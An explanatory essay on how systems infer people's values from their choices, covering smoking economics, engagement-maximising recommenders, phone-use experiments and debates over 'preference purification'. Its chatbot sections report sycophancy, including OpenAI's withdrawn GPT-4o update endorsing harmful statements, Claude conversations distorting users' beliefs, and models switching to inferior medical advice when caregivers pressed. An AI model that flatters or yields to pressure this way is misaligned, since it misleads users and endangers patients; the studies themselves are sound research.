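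The third experiment showed 50 people the two donut visits and the single café visit, and 54% of them thought the diner preferred the café. This seems close to the model's 0.59, but 54% is a share of people and 0.59 is a degree of belief. The margin of error was also 7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with an even split. The experiment is better evidence against the simple rule that people value most what they choose most often, because about half the participants did not follow it. Because the diners were fictional, the model's inferences could only be checked against human judgments, and Evans and colleagues list finding alternatives to that standard as a priority.

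### Two accounts of smoking

Addiction is a difficult test for any method that infers values from choices, because people repeat the behaviour for years and often say they want to stop. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available. He may be in denial about the health effects, or think he would inevitably start again. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour well across many hypothetical situations, but he may still not value it.

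Economists disagree about how to interpret smokers like Bob, and the answer affects how heavily governments should tax cigarettes. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, treat addiction as part of a consistent plan. In their model, past smoking makes the next cigarette more desirable but lowers the smoker's wellbeing. Rational smokers consider this future harm along with the price of a cigarette, and smoke if the benefit outweighs both.

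The model does not imply that addicts are happy, since people may become addicted because of a bereavement or a divorce. But Becker and Murphy say addicts would be "even more unhappy" if someone prevented them from consuming. They compare smokers who say they want to quit but can't to single people who say they want to marry but can't. In their view, both will make the change when they find a way to do it whose long-term benefits exceed its short-term losses by enough.

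The model predicts that smokers will cut down before an expected price rise. Smoking now makes smoking later more attractive, so someone who expects to smoke less next year has less reason to smoke today. Gruber and Köszegi tested this in *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (2001), using cigarette tax rises that American states had passed but not yet brought into force. Birth records showed that mothers smoked less once a state had passed a tax rise, even before it took effect. This is evidence against the view that smokers ignore the future.

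Smokers who cut down in advance may not be planning consistently. Gruber and Köszegi built a second model with the same kind of addiction but with present bias, and it also predicts that smokers cut down in advance. Their data could not distinguish between the two models.

Other behaviour seems to fit present bias better. Participants in one study tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette they smoked above a daily limit. A consistent planner would generally have no use for such a penalty, because they would keep to the limit without it. Among high-school seniors who smoked, 56% said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31% had quit by then. Adults' failed attempts to quit are weaker evidence. Gruber and Köszegi accept that rational smokers might try quitting to find out how hard it is, but doubt that they would need so many attempts.

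| | Becker and Murphy | Gruber and Köszegi |
|---|---|---|
| What smoking reflects | A consistent plan | A plan that the smoker's present bias disrupts |
| Response to an announced tax rise | Smokes less at once | Smokes less at once |
| Harm the tax should reflect | Harm to others | Harm to others, and part of the harm to the smoker |
| Recommended tax | Based on harm to others alone | At least about $1 a pack higher |

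The recommended taxes differ because of the harm smokers do to themselves. Gruber and Köszegi put this harm at $30.45 a pack, counting only the 6.1 years of life the average smoker loses. A widely cited estimate of the harm to others was about 33 cents a pack, leaving out second-hand smoke and the long-run costs of low birth weight. In Becker and Murphy's model, smokers already take the harm to themselves into account, so that harm is no reason to tax them.

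Gruber and Köszegi assume a mild present bias, in which smokers give everything beyond the current month only 90% of its proper weight. Such smokers neglect about a tenth of the $30.45, or $3. The best tax is somewhat lower, because smokers who foresee their lapses already restrain themselves. It ranges from $0.33 to $2.89, depending on how persistent the habit is. Smoking settled at its new level fairly quickly after past tax rises, so Gruber and Köszegi ruled out the lowest figures and set a minimum of roughly $1. The average cigarette tax at the time was 65 cents.

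These figures assume that a smoker's long-run preferences are the right measure of their welfare. Gruber and Köszegi also prove that, in their model, a small tax benefits the smoker as judged at every moment, including moments of temptation. The tempted smoker loses almost nothing by smoking slightly less today, and also wants to smoke less in future. The case for some extra tax therefore doesn't require favouring the long-run self, although the size of the tax depends on doing so. All of this assumes that smokers are present-biased. If Becker and Murphy describe them correctly, the extra dollar penalises people for doing what they want.

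Later evidence gives Becker and Murphy some support. *Eggs When Young, Chicken When Old* (Piccoli and Tiezzi, 2023) used a Russian survey that tracked how much the same people smoked over time. Piccoli and Tiezzi included past, present and future prices in their equations so that they could test for present bias. They found none in adults aged 30 to 65 or in smokers aged 21 or under. However, the young smokers gave the next period's wellbeing a weight of only 0.54, compared with 0.97 for the adults. Piccoli and Tiezzi regard this as a form of inconsistency over a lifetime, since people who discount the future this heavily when young may later judge their early choices differently.

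The Russian result does not settle the argument. The test distinguishes smokers with consistent preferences from naive ones, but Gruber and Köszegi's tax figures are for smokers who foresee their lapses. The survey waves were also about a year apart, but present bias in smoking may operate over days or weeks.

### Deep values and surface preferences

Language models can infer a person's preferences from a few written examples, but they too can mistake a pattern in someone's choices for what that person cares about. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, give the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain treatments. These doctors all happen to practise family medicine. An assistant might conclude that the patient wants family doctors and stop suggesting specialists who explain things just as well.

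The benchmark deliberately creates such coincidences. In each test, a user always prefers options that combine a particular deep value with a particular surface feature. For example, the user might choose an AI agent that avoids harm and uses formal language over one that promotes justice and uses informal language. After 5, 20 or 40 such choices, the pairings switch, and the language model has to predict whether the user will choose an agent that avoids harm and uses informal language or one that promotes justice and uses formal language. The score is the share of predictions that follow the deep value, so random guessing would give 0.5.

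Nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta, all from April 2025 or earlier, scored 0.30 on average. Scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.40, so every model followed the surface feature more often than the value. Extra examples made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 0.25, apparently because they often focused on the surface features when reasoning. Explicitly telling them to follow the deep value raised the average only to 0.33.

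A low score does not show how often a model was wrong, because the user's choices fit both explanations equally well, and some people may really care more about formal language than about the value that came with it. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the choice that matches the value is not always reasonable, and that such perfect coincidences may be unrealistic. But these caveats do not explain why the models still mostly followed the surface feature after being told to follow the value. In a separate check, the models were highly accurate when the researchers told them which values the options expressed, which suggests that their difficulty was in working out the value from the choices.

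## What happens when a system optimises for a bias?

A system that has mistaken a bias for a value supplies more of whatever triggers the bias. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a system to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest might have welcomed a refill.

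Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model of an online platform in the host's position. They assume that the platform aims only to improve its users' wellbeing, not to make a profit, so any harm in the model comes from a mistaken view of users. The platform cannot observe wellbeing, so it maximises engagement, meaning the number of items a user watches in a session.

### Two selves sharing one feed

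Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After every item, the impulsive self wants the next one with probability p. If it does, the user carries on without thinking. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

The reflective self gets an average value v from each item for as long as it is interested, and after each item it remains interested with probability q. W is what the user could have gained by doing something else in the same time. While the interest lasts, the user watches 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. The reflective self would then like to leave, but the impulsive self keeps the user watching for another p/(1 − p) items on average. These are worth nothing to the reflective self and cost W each. Adding the two phases gives:

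Items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self foresees all this and does not open the app if the net benefit would be negative. The next table shows the results for v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8.

| Moreishness (p) | Items watched | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

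As the content becomes more moreish, engagement almost triples while the user loses nearly all the benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with a net benefit of exactly zero. Beyond that level the user quits entirely, or goes "cold turkey", so engagement would grow steadily and then collapse. The collapse depends on the user's foresight, and someone who underestimated how moreish the feed was might keep coming back even though it left them worse off.

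Engagement can also rise because the content has improved. If p is 0 and q rises from 0.8 to about 0.83, sessions lengthen from five items to six and the net benefit rises from 10 to 12. Raising p to 0.5 instead lengthens sessions by the same amount, but the net benefit falls from 10 to 9. A platform that knows only the average session length cannot tell these cases apart.

Content that appeals to impulse may often be more enjoyable too. Suppose the value of an item is 3 + p instead of 3. The user's benefit then peaks at about 11.5, when sessions last about six items. Engagement peaks at almost 20 items, where the benefit is zero. A platform that pursued engagement would therefore increase the user's benefit at first and then reduce it to nothing.

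Kleinberg and colleagues prove that there are only two reasons why the most engaging content may not be the best for the user. It may be harder to stop consuming, or it may hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item. The second reason, which involves no bias, applies to a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done.

They also prove that engagement is a good guide when no item is very moreish and all items have roughly the same value. For example, suppose p is never above 0.1, every item's value is within 0.1 of 3, and a session with the best content lasts five items. Choosing the most engaging content then reduces the user's benefit by at most about 1.3, out of around 10.

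The model counts only the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones, which is a normative assumption. If the user gets some rest or pleasure from the extra videos, the loss is smaller than the formula implies. The model shows how a well-meaning platform could harm its users, but not how often this happens.

### What it takes for a user to correct the feed

Users might try to teach a platform what they really want by ignoring everything else. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how far ahead they would have to look for this to be worthwhile. In the model, the reflective self decides whether to start an item and the impulsive self determines how long the user stays with it. The platform is designed to maximise the total time the user spends.

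One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. The singer's songs keep the person listening for longer, so the platform tends to play them. To change this, the listener has to decline the songs, which means giving up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later.

Suppose calm music is worth b to this listener and the singer's songs are worth a smaller amount, a. If enough other users like the songs for the platform to play them by default, turning them down pays only for a listener who looks ahead more than

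b / (b − a)

steps. With b = 5 and a = 2, looking two steps ahead is enough. With a = 4 it takes more than five. Steering is therefore hardest when the tempting option is almost as good as the better one, although each wrong recommendation also costs less in that case. Listeners who do not look far enough ahead accept every song, and their regret keeps growing because the platform never learns to play anything else.

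A button for showing disinterest makes this easier, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. If the songs hold the listener twice as long as calm music and pressing the button lowers the listener's utility by 0.5, the threshold for a = 4 drops from 5 steps to 3.5. The button helps only if the platform acts on it, and it is doubtful whether TikTok acts on its "Not interested" button. Shirali also assumes that users know what they would find rewarding and that the platform knows how each kind of user behaves, so steering a real platform may be harder.

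### The simulated video recommender

Gorman and Armstrong used a simulation to quantify the harm of ignoring the difference between values and biases. Their simulated recommender picks one video a day for a user from 1,000 new ones, and they averaged the results over 150 users. It is optimised only to get the user to watch the video to the end. It does not try to infer what the user values, but a designer who took every completed video as proof that the user wanted it would build the same system.

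Five numbers between 0 and 1 describe how well a video might suit a user's preferences, covering things like genre and storyline. Another five describe features that work on the user's irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. Each user has ten matching numbers for their tastes and their susceptibility to such tricks. The chance that the user watches the whole video is

P(watch) = exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

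where Δ_R is the distance between the video's preference features and the user's, and Δ_p is the same distance for the irrationality features. A perfect match on all ten numbers makes watching certain. Mismatches of either kind lower the chance equally, so a video can make up for being a poor fit with someone's tastes by being a good fit with their weaknesses.

Only the preference features affect how much the user gains:

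Reward for watching = 10 − 100Δ_R²

Whatever else the user might have done has a reward of 0. Watching is therefore worthwhile only if Δ_R² is below 0.1.

One recommender knew everything about the user and chose the video they were most likely to finish. By the usual measure, it succeeded about 77% of the time, but it harmed users, leaving them with an average reward of about −2.4. An aligned recommender, which chose the video that best matched the user's preferences, succeeded only about 46% of the time but left users with an average reward of about +3.

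Three other recommenders started with less information and learned from what the user watched. All of them left users worse off than if those users had done something else, and their results approached those of the fully informed system as they learned. The one that started with information about only the user's preferences did the least harm at first. It became more harmful as it learned the user's irrationalities and began to choose videos that suited the user's tastes less but were more likely to keep them watching.

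These results depend heavily on the value of the alternatives. If an unwatched video leaves the user with 0, replacing the 10 in the reward formula with a larger number adds the difference to the reward from every video watched. Adding about 3 raises the all-knowing system's average to zero, because 0.77 × 3.1 ≈ 2.4. If the number replacing the 10 is above about 27, the all-knowing system does better for users than the aligned system, because its videos are watched more often. Nearly any video is then better than the alternatives, so people benefit from being persuaded to watch. The aligned system ignores whether the user will watch, so it would no longer be choosing what is best for them.

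The simulation therefore shows that exploiting people's biases can leave them worse off than giving no recommendation, but only if they had something reasonably good to do instead. It may also understate the harm, since it doesn't count any harm from the exploitation itself. Gorman and Armstrong note that in practice, exploiting irrationalities can distort people's preferences, and that people may suffer if they know or suspect it is happening.

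### How much phone use people would rather avoid

A field experiment gives a better idea of the size of the problem. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults and asked them to install an app that recorded their smartphone use. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers assigned two treatments at random and independently of each other.

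In one treatment, participants could set a daily time limit for each app. Changes took effect the next day, and most participants could not immediately override a limit once they reached it. They received no payment for using the limits, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept using them through the final weeks. Their use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Like the smokers who tore up dollar bills, they were willing to pay to restrict themselves, valuing three more weeks of the feature at an average of $4.20.

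The other treatment paid participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. This suggests that use is partly a habit.

Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in an economic model. They estimated that participants would use the apps 48 minutes less per day, or 31% less, if they had no self-control problems, meaning that they used the apps only as much as they would have chosen in advance. This reduction is more than double the effect of the limits because the model includes how the habit gradually weakens. The estimate depends on assumptions about the shape of demand and how quickly habits fade, but most of the alternatives the researchers tried gave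 larger effects.

If the estimate is right, a system that treated all this use as reflecting people's values would be wrong about nearly a third of it. The share varied widely between people. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones.

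The brief puts the resulting loss at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across American social media users. It also cites estimates that individual platforms are worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to Americans. So a product can exploit a bias and still be worth having, although a version that people used only as much as they wanted would be worth more.

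Using the apps less had modest effects on wellbeing. The payments improved an overall wellbeing index by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better and were less distracted. Neither treatment had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. The participants were volunteers, the experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, and short videos have become much more popular since then. The researchers guided participants through setting their limits, and expect that offering the feature without this guidance would have had less effect.

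Newer trials suggest the same thing but measure the bias less directly. In a 2025 study, people who deactivated Facebook or Instagram for an additional five weeks improved by about 0.05 standard deviations on a similar index. Deactivation removes both wanted and unwanted use, so this result provides little evidence about how much harm the unwanted use does.

In *Seeing Your Mindless Face*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested interruptions to short-video viewing in a laboratory with 84 people. Their app periodically showed viewers their own live image, a selfie, their name or a black screen. The cues helped people stop watching voluntarily, which suggests that some of the viewing was automatic. The black screen was meant as a control, but it was the version participants most wanted to use. Some said they preferred their faint reflection in it to a live picture. This makes it hard to separate the effect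 of seeing oneself from that of the pause.

### Chatbots trained on approval

A chatbot can make the same mistake when developers train it on users' approval. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so training can teach the model sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. Someone who asks whether a business plan is sound may enjoy hearing that it is brilliant, but they need to know whether it will work.

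On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version endorsed harmful statements by users, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company uses signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it explains that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, so the model's answers became "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

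*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for related problems in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Claude is a chatbot made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers work. Another AI model rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, to replace the user's moral judgements, or to take over decisions that depended on the user's values. The researchers call this disempowerment potential, because a transcript rarely shows what someone values or what they did next.

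Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the chatbot might seriously distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be about 76,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% of those about software development.

About 0.048% of conversations contained evidence that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief, and 0.018% contained evidence that the user had acted against their own values. For example, some people sent a partner or relative messages that the chatbot had written, then said the words did not feel like their own. Sharma and colleagues regard these rates as a lower bound, since many people would not return to the chatbot to complain.

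The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate. Those with moderate or severe potential in any of the three categories received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when the user had acted against their own values, but the researchers often identified these cases from the user's expressions of regret.

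Higher ratings do not prove that these users preferred to be misled. People who leave ratings may differ from other users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that people may sometimes want to defer to someone else, which could be a real preference. The ratings do show that a developer who relied on approval would have little reason to reduce such conversations.

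Developers usually train a preference model to predict which answers people will favour, and use its scores to train the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 360 prompts likely to elicit disempowering replies and used the preference model to choose among up to 32 answers to each. Selecting answers this way made disempowering replies neither much more nor much less common. This preference model therefore did not reproduce the users' apparent preference for such replies, but it did not counteract it either.

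### When the user asks for worse care

*When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, October 2026) used a simulated caregiver who asked a chatbot for medical advice about someone else. The 450 cases were based on clinical guidelines and divided equally between older adults, children and animals. Each had a recommended treatment and a clinically inferior alternative. The caregiver asked neutral questions in one version and wanted the inferior option in another, while the facts about the patient stayed the same.

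Five of the six main models gave appropriate advice in at least 88% of cases when they first answered a neutral question. For the cases each model had answered appropriately, the researchers then counted how often its advice became inappropriate within five exchanges.

| Model | Neutral questions | Caregiver wants the inferior option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 32.7% |
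| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8% | 74.9% |

Most of the increase in inappropriate advice came after the first answer. Claude Sonnet 5 gave such advice in 7.1% of cases at first and in 42.0% by the second exchange. In one conversation, it offered unnecessary acid-suppressing medicine for a baby's spit-up while still stating the medical objections. When the caregiver wanted the inferior option, 78% to 91% of failures, depending on the model, could have caused moderate or severe harm.

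A caregiver who requests poor treatment usually still wants the patient to get better, so a chatbot that agrees may be serving the caregiver's fear or misunderstanding instead of their values. But some caregivers face real problems of cost or practicality. If the chatbot agrees to their requests, it could serve a real value of theirs at the patient's expense, which is a different kind of failure.

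Mishra and colleagues therefore also used 112 of the cases about older adults to compare requests from caregivers with requests from the patients themselves. Asking for the inferior option raised the failure rate by 35.4 percentage points when the patient asked and 33.4 when a caregiver did, a difference that could be due to chance. When a caregiver asked, the models asked about the patient's wishes in only 12.6% of the answers in which their advice first became inappropriate.

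Telling the models to put the patient's care first helped somewhat. In the children's cases, the instruction lowered Claude Sonnet 5's failure rate from 56.7% to 42.1% when caregivers combined a request for the inferior option with other pressure, such as fear or appeals to their own authority.

The simulated caregivers kept repeating their requests, so these figures do not show how often such failures happen in practice. An AI judge also made most of the assessments. In a smaller sample, the request raised the failure rate by 46.7 percentage points according to the judge, but by only 20.0 and 16.7 points according to two medical trainees.

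### Why the error is hard to notice

When a system optimises for a bias, people behave much as they would if it had inferred their values correctly. They finish the video or approve of the answer, and the system counts this as evidence that its inference was correct.

Testing a product on real users may not reveal that it exploits a bias. Companies often run A/B tests, which compare how different groups respond to two versions. If the measure is engagement or approval, the version that exploits a bias better can win. OpenAI reported that its sycophantic update had looked good in most of its automated evaluations, and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The user tests measured time spent and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, according to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI was not using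 any test that specifically tracked sycophancy. In a 2025 blog post, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that he thought the biggest failure was overruling those testers because of the test results.

User frustration can raise a metric that is meant to measure success. Gorman and Armstrong describe a website experiment in which some people clicked more because they could not find what they were looking for. A system that maximised clicks would have made the site harder to use.

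In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the clearest warning is the user quitting, but even that is ambiguous. People may stay away because the content is worthless to them, or because they value it but know they would watch too much. A browser add-on that reordered the feed for the user's benefit would face the same difficulty, because it would have only the same viewing data to work from.

Asking people can help, especially when they are away from the feed. More than half the participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment said they used their smartphones too much, which their usage data alone would not have shown. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing survey answers with session lengths. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but also very moreish. But surveys produce far less data than viewing records, and they need to cover each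 change a platform makes. Allcott and colleagues say more research is needed to distinguish features people enjoy from features they would choose in advance to do without, since both increase the time people spend.

People can report overuse because they notice it, at least afterwards, but they may not notice that a chatbot has misled them. Most of the users in Sharma and colleagues' study who adopted distorted beliefs kept them and expressed no regret, even though some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. A satisfaction survey would probably miss these users too, because they do not know anything is wrong.

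## How do real preferences get dismissed as irrational?

A designer who has seen a feed exploit people's weaknesses might build a system that disregards any choice that looks irrational. If the system's test for irrationality is wrong, it will disregard things that people want.

### When the person knows more than the system

A sensible choice can look foolish to an observer who is missing a fact. The economist Douglas Bernheim describes a party guest, Norma, who says she would be happier drinking wine than soda but chooses soda because she has to drive home. A system that doesn't know about the drive might conclude that she is shy or acting out of habit, and bring her the wine. Asking her how she felt would not have prevented this mistake, because her remark about happiness was sincere but left out the drive.

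In Heidhues and Strack's example, the analyst diagnosed present bias in someone who was sensibly waiting for a convenient day, because the person knew how much trouble the task would be on each day and the analyst did not. Evans and colleagues' system allowed for diners who didn't know that a restaurant was closed, but a system also has to allow for people who know something it doesn't.

### Choices that break the axioms

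An observer with all the facts can still apply the wrong standard of rationality. The usual standard in economics is expected utility theory, in which a rational person values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. In the 1950s the economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that many people make in a way the theory forbids. This version is from the statistician Leonard Savage:

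| | Chance of $2,500,000 | Chance of $500,000 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Gamble 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Gamble 3 | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| Gamble 4 | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. Let u be the utility of $500,000, U the utility of $2,500,000, and 0 the utility of winning nothing. Preferring gamble 1 means u > 0.10U + 0.89u, or 0.11u > 0.10U. Preferring gamble 4 means 0.10U > 0.11u. No values of u and U satisfy both inequalities.

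*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses a proposal for correcting such choices in medicine. A doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who earlier answered a survey about hypothetical treatments. If the answers break the rules of expected utility theory, the doctor fits a model that includes distortions in how the patient weighs probabilities, then removes the distortions and acts on the preferences that remain.

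Infante and colleagues ask what the patient got wrong. People who choose gambles 1 and 4 have no false beliefs about the odds, because the experimenter has just told them what they are. To many people, the step from a 99% chance to certainty matters more than the step from 10% to 11%. If the patient cares about certainty in this way, the correction removes something they wanted from the treatment.

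Savage, who helped found the theory, made the choices it forbids when he first saw the problem. He then imagined each gamble as a draw from 100 lottery tickets. Within each pair of gambles, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he takes, so he reasoned that only the first 11 tickets should affect his decision. On this view the two choices are the same, so Savage switched to gamble 3 and said he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with his changing his mind, but they doubt that his reasoning was the only correct way to reflect on the problem, since he could also have kept his first choices and given up the axiom.

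*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* goes further, arguing that expected utility theory is both unnecessary and insufficient for rational agency. It is unnecessary because people can have values that do not reduce to a common scale. Someone torn between a career abroad and living near their parents may have no ranking of the two, even after careful thought, but the theory requires one. It is insufficient because it does not determine which preferences are acceptable, so someone could satisfy it while pursuing a terrible goal.

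Defenders of the theory usually reply that inconsistent people can be exploited. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a penny for each swap they like. A trader can keep offering them swaps until they run out of pennies, which makes them a "money pump". A system has good reason to step in when someone is losing money this way. But people can avoid being exploited without obeying the theory. Infante and colleagues describe a person who never swaps anything. No trader can exploit this person, although no single ranking of the goods explains why they always keep what they have.

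Money pumps also seem to be rare. *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (Gigerenzer, 2018) cites a review by Arkes and colleagues of more than 100 studies of circular preferences, none of which showed that a person could be exploited continually. The review also found that people largely stopped reversing their preferences depending on how an experimenter asked once the reversals cost them money or they received financial feedback. That gives the defenders some support, since people may be dropping choices they themselves consider mistakes. Gigerenzer acknowledges that a lack of evidence that biases do harm does not prove they are harmless.

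### Which details are allowed to matter

Economists also commonly assume that irrelevant details should not affect a rational person's preferences. To apply this rule, someone has to decide which details are irrelevant. Armstrong's *Three anchorings* uses three situations to show how that judgement can shift. In each, changing one detail changes the price people will pay for chocolate.

Almost everyone calls the effect of the irrelevant number a bias. The rude seller is a less clear case, because rudeness doesn't affect how the chocolate tastes, but many people would say it is reasonable to take it into account when dealing with another person. If one batch of chocolate is delicious and another disgusting, Armstrong expects almost nobody to call the effect of that difference a bias, since "taste" is practically another word for preference.

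Armstrong predicted how people would judge these cases but didn't run an experiment. The predictions are plausible, though, and they suggest that a simple rule would make mistakes. If a system treated every effect of presentation as a bias, it would send the buyer back to the rude seller to save a few pence. It would also make mistakes if it treated every effect as a preference, because it would then count the irrelevant number's effect as part of what people want.

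In other cases, it is unclear what the corrected preference would be. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment that gave some students a coffee mug and asked how much they would sell it for. Other students could choose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups could go home with either a mug or cash, but the median value was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. Being told that you already own a mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as much, but that doesn't make $3.12 the true value. A system that assumed it was would sell an owner's mug for $5, which would leave the owner worse off if the mug is worth $7.12 to them.

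### Is there a rational agent inside?

Many behavioural economists try to work out what a person would have chosen without such errors, and use that to measure their welfare. Infante and colleagues call this "preference purification". A well-known version comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudges" (ways of presenting options that steer people without removing any choices). They say they want to make people better off by those people's own judgement. Their standard is what a person would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

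Infante and colleagues object that this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Removing the shell's errors should then reveal the agent's consistent preferences. Economists have explained departures from rational choice, but they have taken the inner agent's rationality for granted. They have offered no psychological account of how it reasons and no evidence that its reasoning would produce consistent preferences.

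To test the idea, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who chooses between cream cake and fruit in a cafeteria by taking whichever is nearer the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would bring and how much good the fruit would do. Those facts may not settle which is better for him, because the answer also depends on how much pleasure should count against health. If they don't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whatever is at the front, as Joe does. He could adopt a fixed preference to be consistent, but that preference would be new, and there is no reason to think Joe had it all along.

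Infante and colleagues accept that people who pay more than they need to for identical electricity are probably making a mistake, because hardly anyone disputes that paying less for the same thing is better. Their argument concerns cases such as the mug and the cake, where no standard for the better choice is so widely accepted.

Sunstein defends behavioural welfare economics by arguing, in the summary given in Sugden's *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, that many errors are too obvious and too harmful to wait for a definition of error. That may be enough for the electricity bills, but it does not help a system with the mugs. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, offers a different defence, arguing that purification can rest on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, instead of on a particular process of reasoning.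 Consistency would then be a standard for judging the person from outside, without requiring an inner agent who already meets it. This removes the psychological objection, but consistency still does not determine whether to raise the lower valuation of the mug or reduce the higher one.

Bernheim gives up the idea of "true preferences". He thinks people often construct an overall ranking only when they need to choose, so the result can depend on the circumstances. He separates direct judgements, about things people care about for their own sake, from indirect judgements about how to get them. Suppose Norma picks a yellow box over a red box of apples because she remembers the yellow one being full of bananas. It actually holds pears, which she likes less than apples. Her indirect judgement is wrong, and an adviser can correct it without questioning her taste in fruit. In Bernheim's view, an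 economist should disregard a choice only when the person has misunderstood the options or what they lead to.

The choices that survive this test may still conflict, and Bernheim doesn't try to resolve this. If someone values an object at anything from $3 to $5 depending on how a seller presents it, Bernheim concludes only that owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to them. By the same reasoning, if neither group of students misunderstood the offer, a system should not assume that a mug is worth exactly $3.12 or $7.12. Thoma (2020) also thinks this framework survives Sugden's criticism, provided that economists rethink its foundations. According to Sugden, she suggests starting from what a person currently cares about and asking where ideal, well-informed reasoning would lead. Sugden replies that what a person cares about may shift with momentary cues as much as their choice of cake does.

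Sugden agrees that the fruit-box example shows a mistake but questions a harder case from Bernheim's research. Bernheim and two colleagues described the same investment to people either by its final payout or by its interest rate. When people who misunderstood compound interest valued the investment differently under the two descriptions, the researchers treated the valuation based on the payout as correct. Sugden objects that payouts and interest rates are like two languages for the same facts, and that neither is more correct.

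Suppose someone invests $100 at 7% a year. After ten years they will have about $197. If they forget that interest earns interest, they will expect $170, and telling them the real figure corrects the kind of misunderstanding Bernheim describes. But Sugden doubts that most people untrained in finance calculate any figure at all. If they just find "7%" attractive or unattractive, they have no false belief about the payout for an adviser to correct. So even Bernheim's narrower test can require knowing how someone reached a decision as well as what they chose.

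### The "bias bias" and the hot hand

Gigerenzer thinks researchers have a "bias bias", a systematic tendency to see biases where there is only random error or no demonstrable error at all. One of his examples is a study in which 39 students estimated how many Americans die each year from 41 causes. The students appeared to overestimate deaths from rare causes and underestimate deaths from common ones. But random errors alone produce this pattern when researchers predict the estimates from the true figures. In a later replication, predicting the true figures from the estimates made people appear to have the opposite bias.

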